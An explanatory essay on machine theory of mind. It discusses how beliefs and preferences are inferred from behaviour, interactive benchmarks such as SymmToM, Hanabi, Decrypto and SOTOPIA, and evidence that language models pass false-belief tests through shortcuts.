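| Goes to A, after she hears | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Goes to B, after she hears | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If she goes to A on her next walk, the odds are nine to one that she preferred A all along, and if she goes to B, they are nine to one against. We therefore learn more about her preference from one walk in a new situation than from a thousand in the old one.

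A program that only watches would learn just as much by overhearing a neighbour tell her that A is open as a program that told her itself. Either way, the program needs variety in what it sees. The advantage of taking part is that the program can create the informative situation instead of waiting for it.

Researchers have studied this problem mainly through inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with a person's behaviour and tries to infer the reward they were pursuing. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell acknowledged the ambiguity in the 2000 paper that formally introduced inverse reinforcement learning.

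Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how large the gap is by counting. Suppose there are |S| possible situations with |A| possible actions in each. A complete record of how often the person takes each action in each situation contains |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers. By their count, a description of the person's rewards, beliefs about what leads to what, and patience has

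1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|

numbers. With ten situations and three actions, that makes 321 unknowns and 20 known quantities.

They also give a formula for rewards that always fits the person's choices. It sets the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of how often the person chooses it. If the woman goes to B nine times in ten and to A once, her reward for B is ln 0.9, about −0.11, and her reward for A is ln 0.1, about −2.30. In the standard model, the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its reward, so these rewards give back exactly 0.9 and 0.1. They would fit equally well if she loved A but thought it was closed. But if she then learned that A was open, the formula would still predict that she goes to B nine times in ten.

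Extra assumptions can separate beliefs from preferences. Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. Under this assumption, if A is open, the woman knows it is, so she must prefer B. But this rules out false beliefs, which makes it a strange assumption for studying theory of mind. We could instead assume we know what people want and infer what they believe. Rawat and Rust cite a study that did this with professional tennis players. Since a server presumably wants to win the game, the direction of the serves reveals what the player believes about the chances of winning with each direction. Similarly, if we already knew that the woman prefers A, seeing her walk past it once would suggest that she thinks it is closed.

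Researchers can also watch the same person under different conditions. Rawat and Rust report a 2021 proof that one can recover rewards, up to a constant, from behaviour in two environments that work differently enough. The news about café A has much the same effect, although it changes her beliefs about the world rather than the world itself.

### When the person may not be rational

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) is the published study closest to the café case. In it, a program observes an agent walking around a small grid with a vegetarian café, two doughnut shops and a noodle shop. In one episode, the agent takes a long way round to the café, which has more than one possible explanation. The agent may be avoiding the doughnut shop on the shorter route because it knows it would give in to temptation. Or, if the noodle shop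 is closed, the agent may have been heading for it without knowing it was closed.

The program assigns a probability to each combination of beliefs, preferences and weaknesses. If the agent was confident that the noodle shop was open, its route suggests that it likes noodles a lot, but if it didn't think the shop was open, the route isn't evidence either way. People who judged the same episodes also noticed the ambiguity and offered several explanations.

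In another example, the agent goes to a doughnut shop twice and to the café once. A program that ignores temptation infers that the agent prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' program gives a probability of 0.59 that it prefers the café, because the agent may have given in to temptation on the two doughnut trips. They also give the example of a person who smokes daily and wants to quit. A program could predict very well when this person will smoke and still be wrong about what they value.

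Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem has no general solution. They split a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour π, so that p(R) = π. For any behaviour and any set of wants, there is some planner that connects them. Here are three ways to explain a woman who always goes to B:

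- She wants B and does what she wants.
- She wants nothing in particular, and going to B is a fixed habit.
- She wants to avoid B and always does the opposite of what she wants.

Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem. All three accounts can be stated in little more space than it takes to describe the behaviour itself, while a realistic account takes longer because it has to include the person's actual biases. Choosing the wrong account can also lead to large losses, usually measured as regret, the reward lost compared with the best possible course of action. Whatever a program does on the person's behalf, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some set of wants compatible with everything it has observed.

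More varied observations may not help either. The news about café A separated the two explanations only because both assumed that the woman goes to the café she likes best among those she thinks are open. If she preferred A but avoided it whenever she could go there, she would also go to B after hearing the news, and none of her walks would distinguish her from someone who simply likes B.

The best reply is that people make these inferences every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and conclude that people must share assumptions about one another that they could not have learned from observation alone. A machine would need some of the same assumptions. The review *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* suggests looking for them in brain research. It also describes a method by Siddharth Reddy and colleagues that recovers false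 beliefs in practice. The method uses people's behavior in several tasks with known goals to infer what they wrongly believe about how things behave, then uses those beliefs to infer their goal in a new task.

Another reply is that the ambiguity is often harmless. Someone who only wants to know how busy café B will be tomorrow doesn't need to know why the woman goes there. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some predictions about changed circumstances are also the same whichever explanation is true. But the ambiguity matters to a friend deciding whether to tell her that A is open.

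I take the proof to limit all learning from behaviour, with or without labels. Labels can even help when a trainer built the simulation and can tell the program which of the simulated women thought that A was closed. The program can then learn how common each type is in the simulation, though real customers may not come in the same proportions.

### Errors that cost different amounts

Supervised learning usually minimises an average error, and the standard measures of error do not depend on how the prediction will be used. They treat two equally large errors the same, even if only one changes a decision and can therefore do harm. A program with a smaller average error can thus lead to worse decisions.

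The friend is deciding whether to tell the woman that café A is open. If she thinks it's closed and nobody tells her, she misses the café she prefers, a loss of 10. If she already knows it's open, telling her is a minor annoyance, a loss of 1. Suppose the true probability that she thinks it's closed is 0.2, and one program estimates 0.05 while another estimates 0.6. The first estimate is much closer, with a squared error of 0.0225 against 0.16.

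Speaking up is the better choice if the probability is above 1/11, or about 0.09. A friend who relies on the more accurate program will therefore say nothing, with an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2. A friend who relies on the less accurate one will speak up, with an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

Operations researchers call the usual procedure "predict, then optimize" because it first estimates the unknown quantities, then chooses the best action as if the estimates were true. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (2022), by Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas, proposed training the predictor on how much worse its estimates make the resulting decisions than the true values would. Rawat and Rust mention a related problem in reinforcement learning, where a program can estimate future reward with low error and still choose its actions badly. A program can also choose well with inaccurate estimates.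 Adding 100 to every estimate would make them all badly wrong but wouldn't change any choice, because the best action would still rank first.

There are two good replies. First, the argument is against one measure of error, and supervised learning can use another. Elmachtoub and Grigas's method does this and still learns from examples with known answers. Second, an accurate prediction is useful for decisions that nobody anticipated during training. Suppose the woman hates interruptions, so the penalty for telling her something she already knows is 5. Speaking up is now worthwhile only if the probability is above one third. The program that estimated 0.6 gives bad advice this time, and the one that estimated 0.05 gives good advice. An estimate of 0.2 would have given good advice in both cases. Yichun Hu, Nathan Kallus and Xiaojie Mao also showed in 2022 that if the predictor can represent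 the true relationship, ordinary prediction can lead to good decisions faster than training on the decisions directly.

So the argument is strongest when the program can't predict accurately and some mistakes do much more harm than others. Both conditions are common when a program tries to predict a person's mental state.

### What still applies to language models

Each argument has one consequence for training a program and another for scoring it.

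| Argument | In training | In scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | The program may learn an unintended rule | The score doesn't reveal which rule it learned |
| Labels | It learns the labeller's judgement | The score measures agreement with the labeller |
| Underdetermination | Similar situations can't separate one mind from another | The key is fair only if the story leaves one explanation |
| Costs | Training reduces errors that change no decision | Accuracy counts harmless and costly errors alike |

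Large language models learn mostly by predicting the next word in ordinary text. The next word is technically a label, but nobody has marked the text with what each person believes, so the objection to labels has little force against this stage of training. Text may even be better evidence about minds than the movements of agents on a grid, since people write things like "I thought the shop was shut". Such reports are selective and sometimes dishonest, but they come from the person who had the belief. The objection does apply when developers train a model further on labelled belief questions, and it applies in full to any benchmark with an answer key.

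Shortcuts remain a concern at both stages, because a model trained on thousands of stories about moved objects may have learned how they usually end. Underdetermination affects every learner, but language models may handle it better than a program given only behavioural data. If people share assumptions about how desires lead to actions, their writing about each other should contain many of them. A model that predicts such text well has probably learned many of these assumptions, including any that are wrong.

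The argument about the consequences of errors applies to next-word prediction as much as to ToMnet. A model that wrongly predicts "open" after "she thought the café was" receives the same penalty whether the sentence comes from a joke or from a message that someone is about to act on. Later training by reward can change this if the reward depends on the consequences of the model's output.

### Learning by watching and by taking part

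Cuzzolin's paper, from June 2026, proposes that machines should learn from both observation and interaction. He starts with a formal definition. An observer learns a process f that assigns a model m to each agent or class of agents:

f: A → m.

The model then takes in the surroundings e and returns what Cuzzolin calls insights, o:

m: e → o.

An insight can be a predicted action, an intention, a belief or an emotion. For instance, a self-driving car might have a model of children as a class. Given a scene with a child on one pavement and an ice cream van on the other, the model would output the insight that the child may run across the road. The observer keeps revising f as it gains experience.

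The definition is very broad because Cuzzolin deliberately leaves open what kind of model m is and what form the insights take. ToMnet arguably satisfies most of it, with its character network in the role of f. Cuzzolin's eight principles for a machine theory of mind are more demanding. The machine should keep learning throughout its life and use its own way of thinking as a first guess about a stranger. It should learn from both watching and acting, combine simulation of others with explicit hypotheses about them, and look for evidence when it is unsure. It should also handle nested minds, produce many kinds of insight and represent its own uncertainty. ToMnet fails several of these, since it stops learning when its training ends and cannot act to reduce its uncertainty.

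In Cuzzolin's scheme, watching corresponds roughly to supervised learning and acting to reinforcement learning. When the machine watches, it compares what it expected someone to do with what they did, as a person might while reading a novel. When it acts, it predicts what others will do, bases its action partly on that prediction, and uses the resulting reward or penalty to correct its model of them. Cuzzolin thinks language models could learn by acting if developers build them into agents that pursue goals and affect their surroundings.

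Cuzzolin combines the principles into a plan for building such systems, which he calls a meta-model. Its central part is a simulation of the other agent, which begins as a copy of the observer's simulation of itself. With experience, this becomes a model of a type of person and, after enough contact, of an individual. The model's uncertainty about someone feeds back into the observer's goals, so learning more about that person can become a goal in itself. Cuzzolin has not built the system, so its advantages are still theoretical.

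In principle, reinforcement learning answers some of the objections to ToMnet. A reward can reflect how serious different errors are, and the machine needs no labels for mental states. It can also act in ways that help it choose between two explanations. Cuzzolin's example is a friend who taps nervously on the table and might be either bored with the conversation or worried about something. Someone sitting at the table can ask the friend instead of waiting for more signs, as an observer must. But the answer "I'm fine" helps only if we assume something about when this friend tells the truth.

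## The case for testing agents that must act

A test built on a finished story can't show whether a machine would ask a nervous friend what is wrong, because the machine has no chance to ask. Asking is one of several ways people use their understanding of others that reading a story never requires.

### What interaction adds

Someone taking part in a situation has to notice that another person's mind matters before reasoning about it. *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, Pynadath and Ustun, 2024) contrasts this spontaneous reasoning with reasoning prompted by a test question. Its example of the spontaneous kind is an assistant that recognises that someone is searching for something and offers to help. Training can also act as a prompt. ToMnet, the network that predicted moves in a grid, had only one task, so it never had to detect when another agent's mind mattered.

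Results are harder to interpret when a test asks no question. Psychologists have tested infants without asking them anything by measuring how long the infants looked at a scene, and Gurney and colleagues acknowledge that these findings have replicated poorly. An offer of help is easier to interpret than looking time, but an assistant that offered help to everyone would also pass this test, so the tester needs to include people who would rather be left alone.

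The agent must next decide how deeply to model the other person. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) describes theory of mind as two steps. The first is choosing whether to model minds and how many to nest, and the second is working out what those minds contain. An agent that models others too shallowly may miss a partner's bad intentions. Modeling them too deeply takes extra time and computation, and in a friendly exchange it may lead the agent to suspect a plot where there is none.

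How deeply an agent should reason about others depends on how deeply they reason. Economists use a game in which everyone names a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. If the others choose at random, the average is about 50 and the best choice is about 33. If everyone else reasons this way and says 33, the best choice is 22. A player who reasons two steps further and says 10 is farther from the target than the players who said 33.

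Wagner and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks do this first step for the model. They took 100 questions each from HI-TOM and FANToM, explained how to count nested beliefs, and asked models only for the order of each question. GPT-4o got 100% right on HI-TOM and 92% on FANToM when it could reason in writing first. No model's score changed when the researchers left out the story. The wording of a question such as "Where does Aiden think Isabella thinks the pear is?" includes each nested belief, so a model can count them without knowing anything about Aiden. These results don't show whether GPT-4o would choose a sensible depth when nobody had asked a question. A fixed story could partly test that by asking for an action without mentioning beliefs, but it could not test whether an agent starts to reason more deeply after a partner has bluffed once.

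A participant may also lack information that it could get. Wagner and colleagues point out that benchmark stories supply everything needed to find the one correct answer. Suppose a user tells an assistant to book "the usual place" and two restaurants fit equally well. If a wrong booking is a loss of 10 for the user and a question is a loss of 1, guessing loses 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average, so the assistant should ask. A test designer can add "ask the user" to the options, but that hints to the assistant that it should consider asking.

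Participants can change what others believe. A reader who understands Sally's mistake can't correct it, but someone in the room could tell her where the marble is. Choosing what to say is harder when one listener should understand and another should not, as when parents discuss a present in front of the child it is for.

Partners also differ. Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, built two simple programs that give and interpret one-word hints based on word similarity, using measures of similarity learned from different text. "Oil" was the fiftieth most similar word to "fire" for one program but not among the first thousand for the other. Each program interpreted its own hints almost perfectly, but a mixed pair failed more often as the hints became more obscure. Testing each program only with a copy of itself would not have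 revealed this.

Finally, a participant's mistakes affect the rest of the interaction. Gurney and colleagues imagine a shopping assistant whose user is buying something extravagant. The user may be celebrating a promotion, in which case a remark about the budget would spoil the moment, or may be about to overdraw the account. A tester could write this up as a fixed story and penalize an unwelcome remark and a missed warning differently. But in a real exchange, a user who has been lectured once may turn the assistant off, and it will then learn nothing more about them.

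### The argument from how people use AI

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs* that, because most language models end up in applications that people talk to, how an application behaves as a result of its model's ability to reason about minds may matter more in practice than the ability itself. Psychologists designed many of the original tests to find children who had trouble understanding others. In people, the abilities that these tests measure correlate with desirable social behaviour, but nobody has established that the same is true of software.

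AI researchers took the role of observer from psychology along with the tests. Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 review which found that in 17 of 23 classic measures for people, the person tested observes the scene from outside. In Ma and colleagues' survey, 12 of 21 AI benchmarks put the model in the same position.

Wang and colleagues prefer to treat understanding as something two parties reach over several turns by correcting each other. They suggest counting how many turns an AI needs to understand someone correctly, or measuring how much its guesses improve with feedback. This can reverse the ranking from a one-shot test. Suppose one assistant understands 70% of requests the first time but never recovers from a misunderstanding, while another understands 60% at first and corrects half of its misunderstandings after a complaint. The first assistant scores higher on a one-shot test, but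 after two turns the second has understood 80% of requests and the first still only 70%.

Wang and colleagues also warn that users may not want an AI to understand them as fully as it can. People using a navigation system, for example, mostly want to reach their destination. An AI that predicts someone's thoughts too accurately may seem intrusive, and one that mirrors their emotions too well may seem manipulative. They therefore propose that researchers study what users want before deciding what a benchmark should reward.

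This position paper has no experiment, and I think it supports testing models with human partners, or good stand-ins for them, rather than interactive tests in general. Most interactive benchmarks pair the model with other programs because people are slow and expensive, but a model that works well with a copy of itself may still be frustrating for people to use as an assistant.

### SymmToM

The environment whose rules make the role of knowledge easiest to follow is SymmToM, which Sclar, Neubig and Bisk (2022), in *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind*, built for reinforcement learning. They wanted every agent to be a full participant, and set four conditions:

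- All agents can take the same actions, so nobody is only a speaker or only a listener.
- Every agent has imperfect information.
- Every agent can observe the others at least in part, since otherwise it would have nothing to base an inference on.
- Gathering information pays, and doing it well depends on what the others know.

The agents move around a square grid that contains pieces of information, represented by numbered tokens. Each agent knows some pieces at the start, and everyone knows who started with what. On each turn, an agent may step to a neighbouring cell and may say one piece it knows. It sees the whole grid but hears only agents in the eight cells around it, so it can see two others standing together without knowing what they told each other.

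An agent earns a point for each new piece of information it hears and a point for each listener to whom its own piece is new. With only these rewards, the agents could gather in one spot, tell each other everything and be finished, so Sclar and colleagues added a forgetting rule. Each agent has its own recharge base, and if it steps there knowing every piece, it earns a large reward and forgets everything except what it started with. With three agents and six pieces, the reward is (3 − 1) × 6 = 12 points. The others can then earn points by telling it things again, if they realise it has forgotten them.

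To play well, an agent needs to keep track of who knows what. Sclar and colleagues gave some of their agents a table K for this purpose, with a row for each piece and a column for each agent. The entry Kᵢⱼ is 1 if the table's owner takes agent j to know piece i, and 0 otherwise. After each turn,

new Kᵢⱼ = (Fᵢⱼ or Sᵢⱼ or old Kᵢⱼ) and not (Bⱼ and Eⱼ).

F records what each agent started with, and S records what it has just learned. B means the agent is on its base, and E means it knows all the pieces.

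### One exchange

Suppose Red started with pieces 1 and 2, Blue with 3 and 4, and Green with 5 and 6. They stand in a row, with Blue in the middle. Blue can hear both others, but Red and Green are too far apart to hear each other. All three speak at once. Red says piece 1, Blue says piece 3, and Green says something Red can't hear.

Red updates its table in three steps. It knows that Blue was close enough to hear piece 1. It heard piece 3 and can see that Green was next to Blue, so Green must have heard piece 3 too. Red is uncertain what Green told Blue.

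| Piece | Red knows it | Blue knows it | Green knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes, from Red | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes, from Blue | Yes | Yes, from Blue |
| 4 | No | Yes | No |
| 5 | No | Perhaps, from Green | Yes |
| 6 | No | Perhaps, from Green | Yes |

Sclar and colleagues tried three ways of filling in the "perhaps" entries. The conservative version ignores exchanges that Red didn't hear, so Red may walk over to Green for a piece that Blue could have supplied. The greedy version assumes that Green said whatever was new to the most listeners. Here pieces 5 and 6 tie, so it has to pick one. If it picks 5 but Green said 6, Red may follow Blue around waiting for a piece that Blue doesn't have. The third version uses a small neural network to estimate a probability for each piece.

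Red earns two points on this turn, one for hearing piece 3 and one for telling Blue piece 1. Blue earns four, because it hears two new pieces and has two listeners.

The forgetting rule makes old mistakes last. When Green steps on its base, Red clears Green's column only if the table shows that Green knew all six pieces. If Red missed one of the conversations in which Green learned them, it concludes that Green was just passing over the base. It then keeps treating Green as informed and sees no point in telling it anything.

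### What the agents scored

Sclar and colleagues trained each kind of agent for 60,000 episodes and repeated the training with nine random seeds (different random starting points). They tested 12 combinations of grid size, number of agents and number of pieces. The table gives their reported average reward per agent for two of these combinations, both with three agents on a 6 by 6 grid.

| Agent | Six pieces | Three pieces |
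|---|---|---|
| No memory | 18 | 40 |
| General-purpose memory | 19 | 39 |
| Table, conservative | 26 | 36 |
| Table, greedy | 26 | 37 |
| Table, estimated probabilities | 20 | 41 |
| Everyone's knowledge revealed | 48 | 42 |
| Simple fixed routine | 53 | 39 |

Giving the agents everyone's true knowledge, the full-information condition, raises the score in the six-piece game from 26, the best any table achieved, to 48. The conservative and greedy tables already accurately record what their owner knows, so most of this difference must come from not knowing what the others know. The rise from 18 to 26 is harder to interpret, because an agent without memory forgets which pieces it has heard itself, and a table helps with that as well as with keeping track of others.

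With only three pieces, all seven scores fall between 36 and 42, and the agents without memory do as well as the rest. So an environment can appear to satisfy all four conditions and still give almost no advantage, in an easy setting, to an agent that tracks what others know. A tester would have to run the full-information condition in each setting to find out whether such tracking could help there.

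The fixed routine beat every learner in the six-piece game. Its agents walk to the centre, recite what they know until they have heard everything, visit their bases and come back. They don't track what the others know, and they always meet because all three follow the same routine. Even with perfect knowledge of the others, the learners reached only 48, so part of their shortfall came from not learning well enough where to go and what to say.

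Each learner was a network with two layers of 64 units, trained from scratch and without language. Sclar and colleagues wrote the table's update rules by hand, and the agents only learned to use it. The results are good evidence that knowing what others know can help a lot in this game, but they can't be used to predict how a language model from 2026 would play it.

### Hanabi

Other environments use richer tasks, usually with language. One of the best known is Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players that researchers proposed as a challenge for AI in 2020. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees every hand except their own. Together they try to build five stacks, one for each colour, from 1 up to 5. On a turn, a player may play a card, discard one, or spend a token to tell a partner which of their cards have a certain colour or number. The score is the sum of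 the highest cards on the stacks, up to 25, and the game ends after three mistakes.

A hint carries little information on its own. If I tell you that your second card is red, you also learn that your other cards are not. You can learn something more useful by asking why I used a token on that card and concluding that I want you to play it, but this only works if I expected you to reason that way.

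Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models playing in teams, with 40 games per model in each main setting. In one setting, the game program gave each player a list of what they could deduce from past hints. The best models, from 2025, averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people and more than 23 for the strongest specialist programs.

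Ramesh and colleagues then withheld the lists and let four of the best models keep their own notes from turn to turn. The average score fell by about 1.2 points for OpenAI's o3 and by about 3.7 for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the apparent weakness in teamwork therefore comes from poor note-keeping. But the models scored below experienced players even when the program kept the notes for them.

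Hanabi is also a good test of adaptation to new partners. Earlier agents trained by reinforcement learning scored about 24 in pairs with copies of themselves and much less with unfamiliar partners, because each had developed private conventions. Language models seem to handle unfamiliar partners better. Teams made up entirely of o4-mini averaged 11.3 when keeping their own notes, teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9, and teams with one Grok 3 Mini among o4-minis scored in between. However, this result covers only one pairing of models, and Ramesh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

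A Hanabi score doesn't show whether the players understood each other's hints, so *LLM-Hanabi* (2025) adds a separate theory-of-mind score. This is the average of first-order and second-order scores over all the hints in a game, and researchers can compare it with the team's points.

### Decrypto

Lupu and colleagues chose a word game to avoid tasks that are hard for language models for other reasons, such as tracking objects or reading maps. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, for instance star, jazz, thunder and plane. Each turn, Alice draws a code of three different digits, such as 2-3-4, and gives a public hint for each digit, which here might be "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob, who knows the keywords, and Eve, who doesn't, each guess the code, and then everyone sees the answer.

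Eve wins if Bob guesses wrong twice or she guesses right twice. Alice and Bob win if they last eight turns. Eve learns from earlier hints, so after "lightning" and "Zeus" she can tell that the third word relates to storms. Alice must therefore keep in mind what Bob knows, what Eve has already heard, and how each will interpret the next hint. Lupu and colleagues count misunderstandings and interceptions, and also measure the length of the game, which depends on both.

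To compare models with people, they recorded ten games in which pairs of people played Alice and Bob and a model played Eve, then replayed the games with models as Bob. The human pairs won 40% of the games. Claude 3.7 won 17% as Bob, and no other model won more than 7%. However, the replays weren't fully interactive, because Alice's hints were already recorded. She couldn't notice that her new partner was struggling and make the next hint easier, as she could for the human Bob.

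Lupu and colleagues also interrupted games to ask Alice what Eve would guess. Eve guessed the code on about 52% of turns, but every model tested except Llama 3.1-70B nearly always predicted that she would. They predicted this even on the first turn, when Eve has no earlier hints to compare with the new ones and has only a one in 24 chance of guessing right. The models apparently treated Eve as if she could see the keywords, and telling them explicitly that she couldn't made no difference. If Alice really expected Eve to succeed, she should have given different hints. All these models are from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date, but the method still works for newer ones.

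### SOTOPIA and MindCraft

Neither game allows much ordinary social interaction. In *SOTOPIA* (Zhou and Zhu, 2023), two agents play characters with private goals, such as a seller who wants a high price and a buyer who wants a low one. The agents talk, gesture and act. GPT-4 and human judges then rate each agent on seven dimensions, including whether it achieved its goal, kept its secrets and preserved the relationship (*SOTOPIA-π*, 2024).

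The overall score is the plain average of the seven. According to *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025), achieving the goal earns from 0 to 10, while respecting social rules earns from −10 to 0, so the best possible average is 45/7, or about 6.4. The average can hide a trade-off, because an agent that achieves its goal by breaking a rule may score the same as one that follows the rules but achieves less. The score also depends on a judge's opinion of the conversation, whereas anyone can work out a Hanabi score by counting the cards.

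A single scene is too short to show whether an agent learns about its partner. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) therefore runs many scenes one after another. Models with a simple memory of past scenes got worse at achieving their goals as the series went on, while people performed consistently.

*MindCraft* (2021), by Cristian-Paul Bara and colleagues, introduced a two-player building task in which the partners must make a particular material and can talk as they work. The players report their own mental states during the game. A program then predicts a player's mental state in three tasks and is scored on how well its predictions match the reports. Because the labels come from the person who had the belief, they avoid much of the trouble with outside annotators. But only the human players act in the game, while the program makes predictions about them. The follow-up study, *Towards Collaborative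 Plan Acquisition through Theory of Mind Modeling in Situated Dialogue* (2023), notes that the original work concentrated on inferring a partner's mental state and did not address how partners arrive at a complete plan together.

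## Do high scores on fixed stories show that beliefs were inferred?

Defenders of fixed tests think a carefully controlled story can show that a model has worked out what Sally believes. Critics point out that a model can arrive at "the basket" in several ways, only one of which is the inference the test is meant to measure. If a correct answer were enough to show that inference, researchers would have less need for games and simulated households.

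| Route to "the basket" | What the model does | A change that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring the belief | Works out what Sally saw, and so what she thinks | None, if it does this reliably |
| Matching a familiar story | Recognises the plot and gives the usual answer | The containers are made of glass |
| Using a regularity of the test | Always names the first location | Sally stays and watches |
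| Tracking objects | Looks up where the marble was when Sally left | Anne phones Sally to tell her about the move |

Object tracking is the hardest of these to classify. A program that records where everything was whenever each character was in the room can answer most Sally-Anne questions without any concept of belief. If it also records who told whom what, it can handle the phone call. As more is added, the record eventually contains all the information Sally has, and it is then unclear what inferring her belief would add.

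### Regular stories and altered ones

Most of the evidence for shortcuts comes from before 2025 and concerns models that are now obsolete, but researchers still use the methods and many of the tests.

In 2019, Le, Boureau and Nickel objected that the stories in ToM-bAbI were too formulaic to test a trained program fairly. The stories have only three plots, so a program can identify the plot from whether Sally leaves and whether she comes back, and then name the first or second container accordingly. Le and colleagues created their own dataset, ToMi, to fix this, but later researchers found similar weaknesses in it.

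Randomly generated stories have a different problem. *Explore Theory of Mind* describes 1,000 stories made from random entrances, exits and object moves, where 91% to 95% of the questions had the same answer whichever character they were about. A model would do very well on such a test by ignoring beliefs and naming the object's real location, so designers have to select stories in which beliefs differ.

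Selecting only those stories creates the opposite bias. An early version of Kosinski's test contained nothing but false beliefs, so a model could pass by always giving the outdated answer. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took stories that GPT-3.5 had passed and changed a detail in each. In the original of one, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would believe the label. The altered story goes as follows:

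*A bag is full of popcorn and has no chocolate in it. It is made of clear plastic, so anyone can see the contents. Its label, however, says "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, which she has never seen before, and reads the label.*

GPT-3.5 then completed a sentence about what Sam believes the bag is full of. It gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%. But when the sentence was about what Sam loves eating and is delighted to have found, it gave "popcorn" 58% and "chocolate" 36%. Ullman had at first reported "chocolate" for that sentence too, and later traced the difference to an extra space in the prompt.

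GPT-3.5 also predicted that Sam would believe the label when she couldn't read, when a friend she trusted had told her about the popcorn, and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In a second set of stories, Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box while John is out. When asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 gave the basket a probability of 99%, although Mark had moved the cat himself.

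Some of these stories are fairer tests than others. In one, Mark phones John to say that he is going to move the cat, and John believes him. But the story ends with the statement that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which might make a careful reader hesitate. The story about the clear plastic bag contains no such conflicting statement.

Ullman argues that a few failures like these should count for more than many successes. If a machine answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261, the failure suggests that it memorised the easy answers. It would be a mistake to average the results and conclude that the machine is 99% of the way to multiplication.

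Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, turned Ullman's examples into a larger test. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle hints from its owner.) These are their results for stories about moved objects:

| Story | An older model, davinci-002 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original false belief | Lower than GPT-4 | 97.5% |
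| Question about the person who moved the object | 93.8% | 68.8% |
| Object on the container instead of in it | 71.4% | 0% |
| Transparent containers | 66.7% | 0% |

GPT-4 did better than the older model on the familiar story and worse on the altered ones, as a model would if it had learned the plot more thoroughly. The older model may have done better on the altered stories because it named the object's real location more often, which is the right answer in all three versions, and not because it understood people better. The samples were also small, averaging about 15 examples for each kind of story about moved objects.

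Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for the errors. People rarely write down the obvious, so training text contains few stories in which someone looks at a transparent box and knows what is inside. Developers also train chatbots to be cooperative, which may lead a model to treat a label as important just because it appears in the story.

Failing an altered story doesn't necessarily show a lack of theory of mind either. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the story about the transparent container a little at a time to find where models went wrong. The models often failed to make the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is inside. A model that misses this inference will misjudge Sam's belief however well it reasons about beliefs in general.

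### Several questions about one belief

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANToM*, checked for shortcuts by asking about the same piece of information in different ways. In one of their conversations, Kailey goes to get a coffee, and while she is away Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever. There are six types of question:

- What breed would Kailey think the dog is? The model answers once in its own words and once by choosing between two options.
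- Who could correctly answer a question about the breed? The model answers once with a list and once with yes or no for each person.
- Who knows that the dog is a golden retriever? Again, the model gives a list and then answers yes or no for each person.

All six depend on knowing who heard Linda. Kim and colleagues call it "illusory" theory of mind when a model answers some of them correctly and fails others that need the same reasoning. They also wrote the wrong answers to the belief questions to share more words with the conversation than the right answers did, so a model that chose answers by matching words would choose wrongly.

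The main comparison with people excluded the question answered in the model's own words and gave credit for a set of questions about a piece of information only if all the remaining answers were right. The best GPT-4 result was 26.6%, from the June 2023 version reasoning in writing, and the October version scored 14.8%. Graduate students scored 87.5%, or 28 of 32 sets.

The gap is smaller than it appears. The students answered only three of the five types of question, because Kim and colleagues considered the yes-or-no versions redundant for people. A score that requires all five answers to be right also falls quickly if a model is merely unreliable. If a model gets each type right 77% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all five right about 27% of the time (0.77⁵), which is close to what GPT-4 scored. Such a model might still be tracking Kailey's knowledge, but imperfectly.

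But the errors were partly systematic. On the list questions, models more often included someone who didn't know the information than left out someone who did. We would expect this if the models sometimes treated everything in the transcript as known to everyone.

### Searching for stories that a model gets wrong

*Explore Theory of Mind* describes a program, ExploreToM, that writes stories designed to make a particular model answer questions incorrectly. It adds events, at most three at a time, questions the model about the unfinished story, and tends to continue the versions that produce the most wrong answers. The events include moves between rooms, private conversations and asymmetries in what characters know that older generators could not represent, such as when someone secretly watches through a camera or is distracted by a phone. A human reader agreed with 99 of the 100 generated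 answers checked.

GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% on one group of these stories, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell to 0% on another. These widely quoted figures are each model's worst result across 18 combinations of events, on stories the program had chosen because the model was failing on them. In a broader sample that also included second-order questions, GPT-4o scored 61% on stories chosen to be hard for it and 68% on stories chosen to be hard for Llama. These scores still show real weaknesses, but smaller ones than the 9% suggests.

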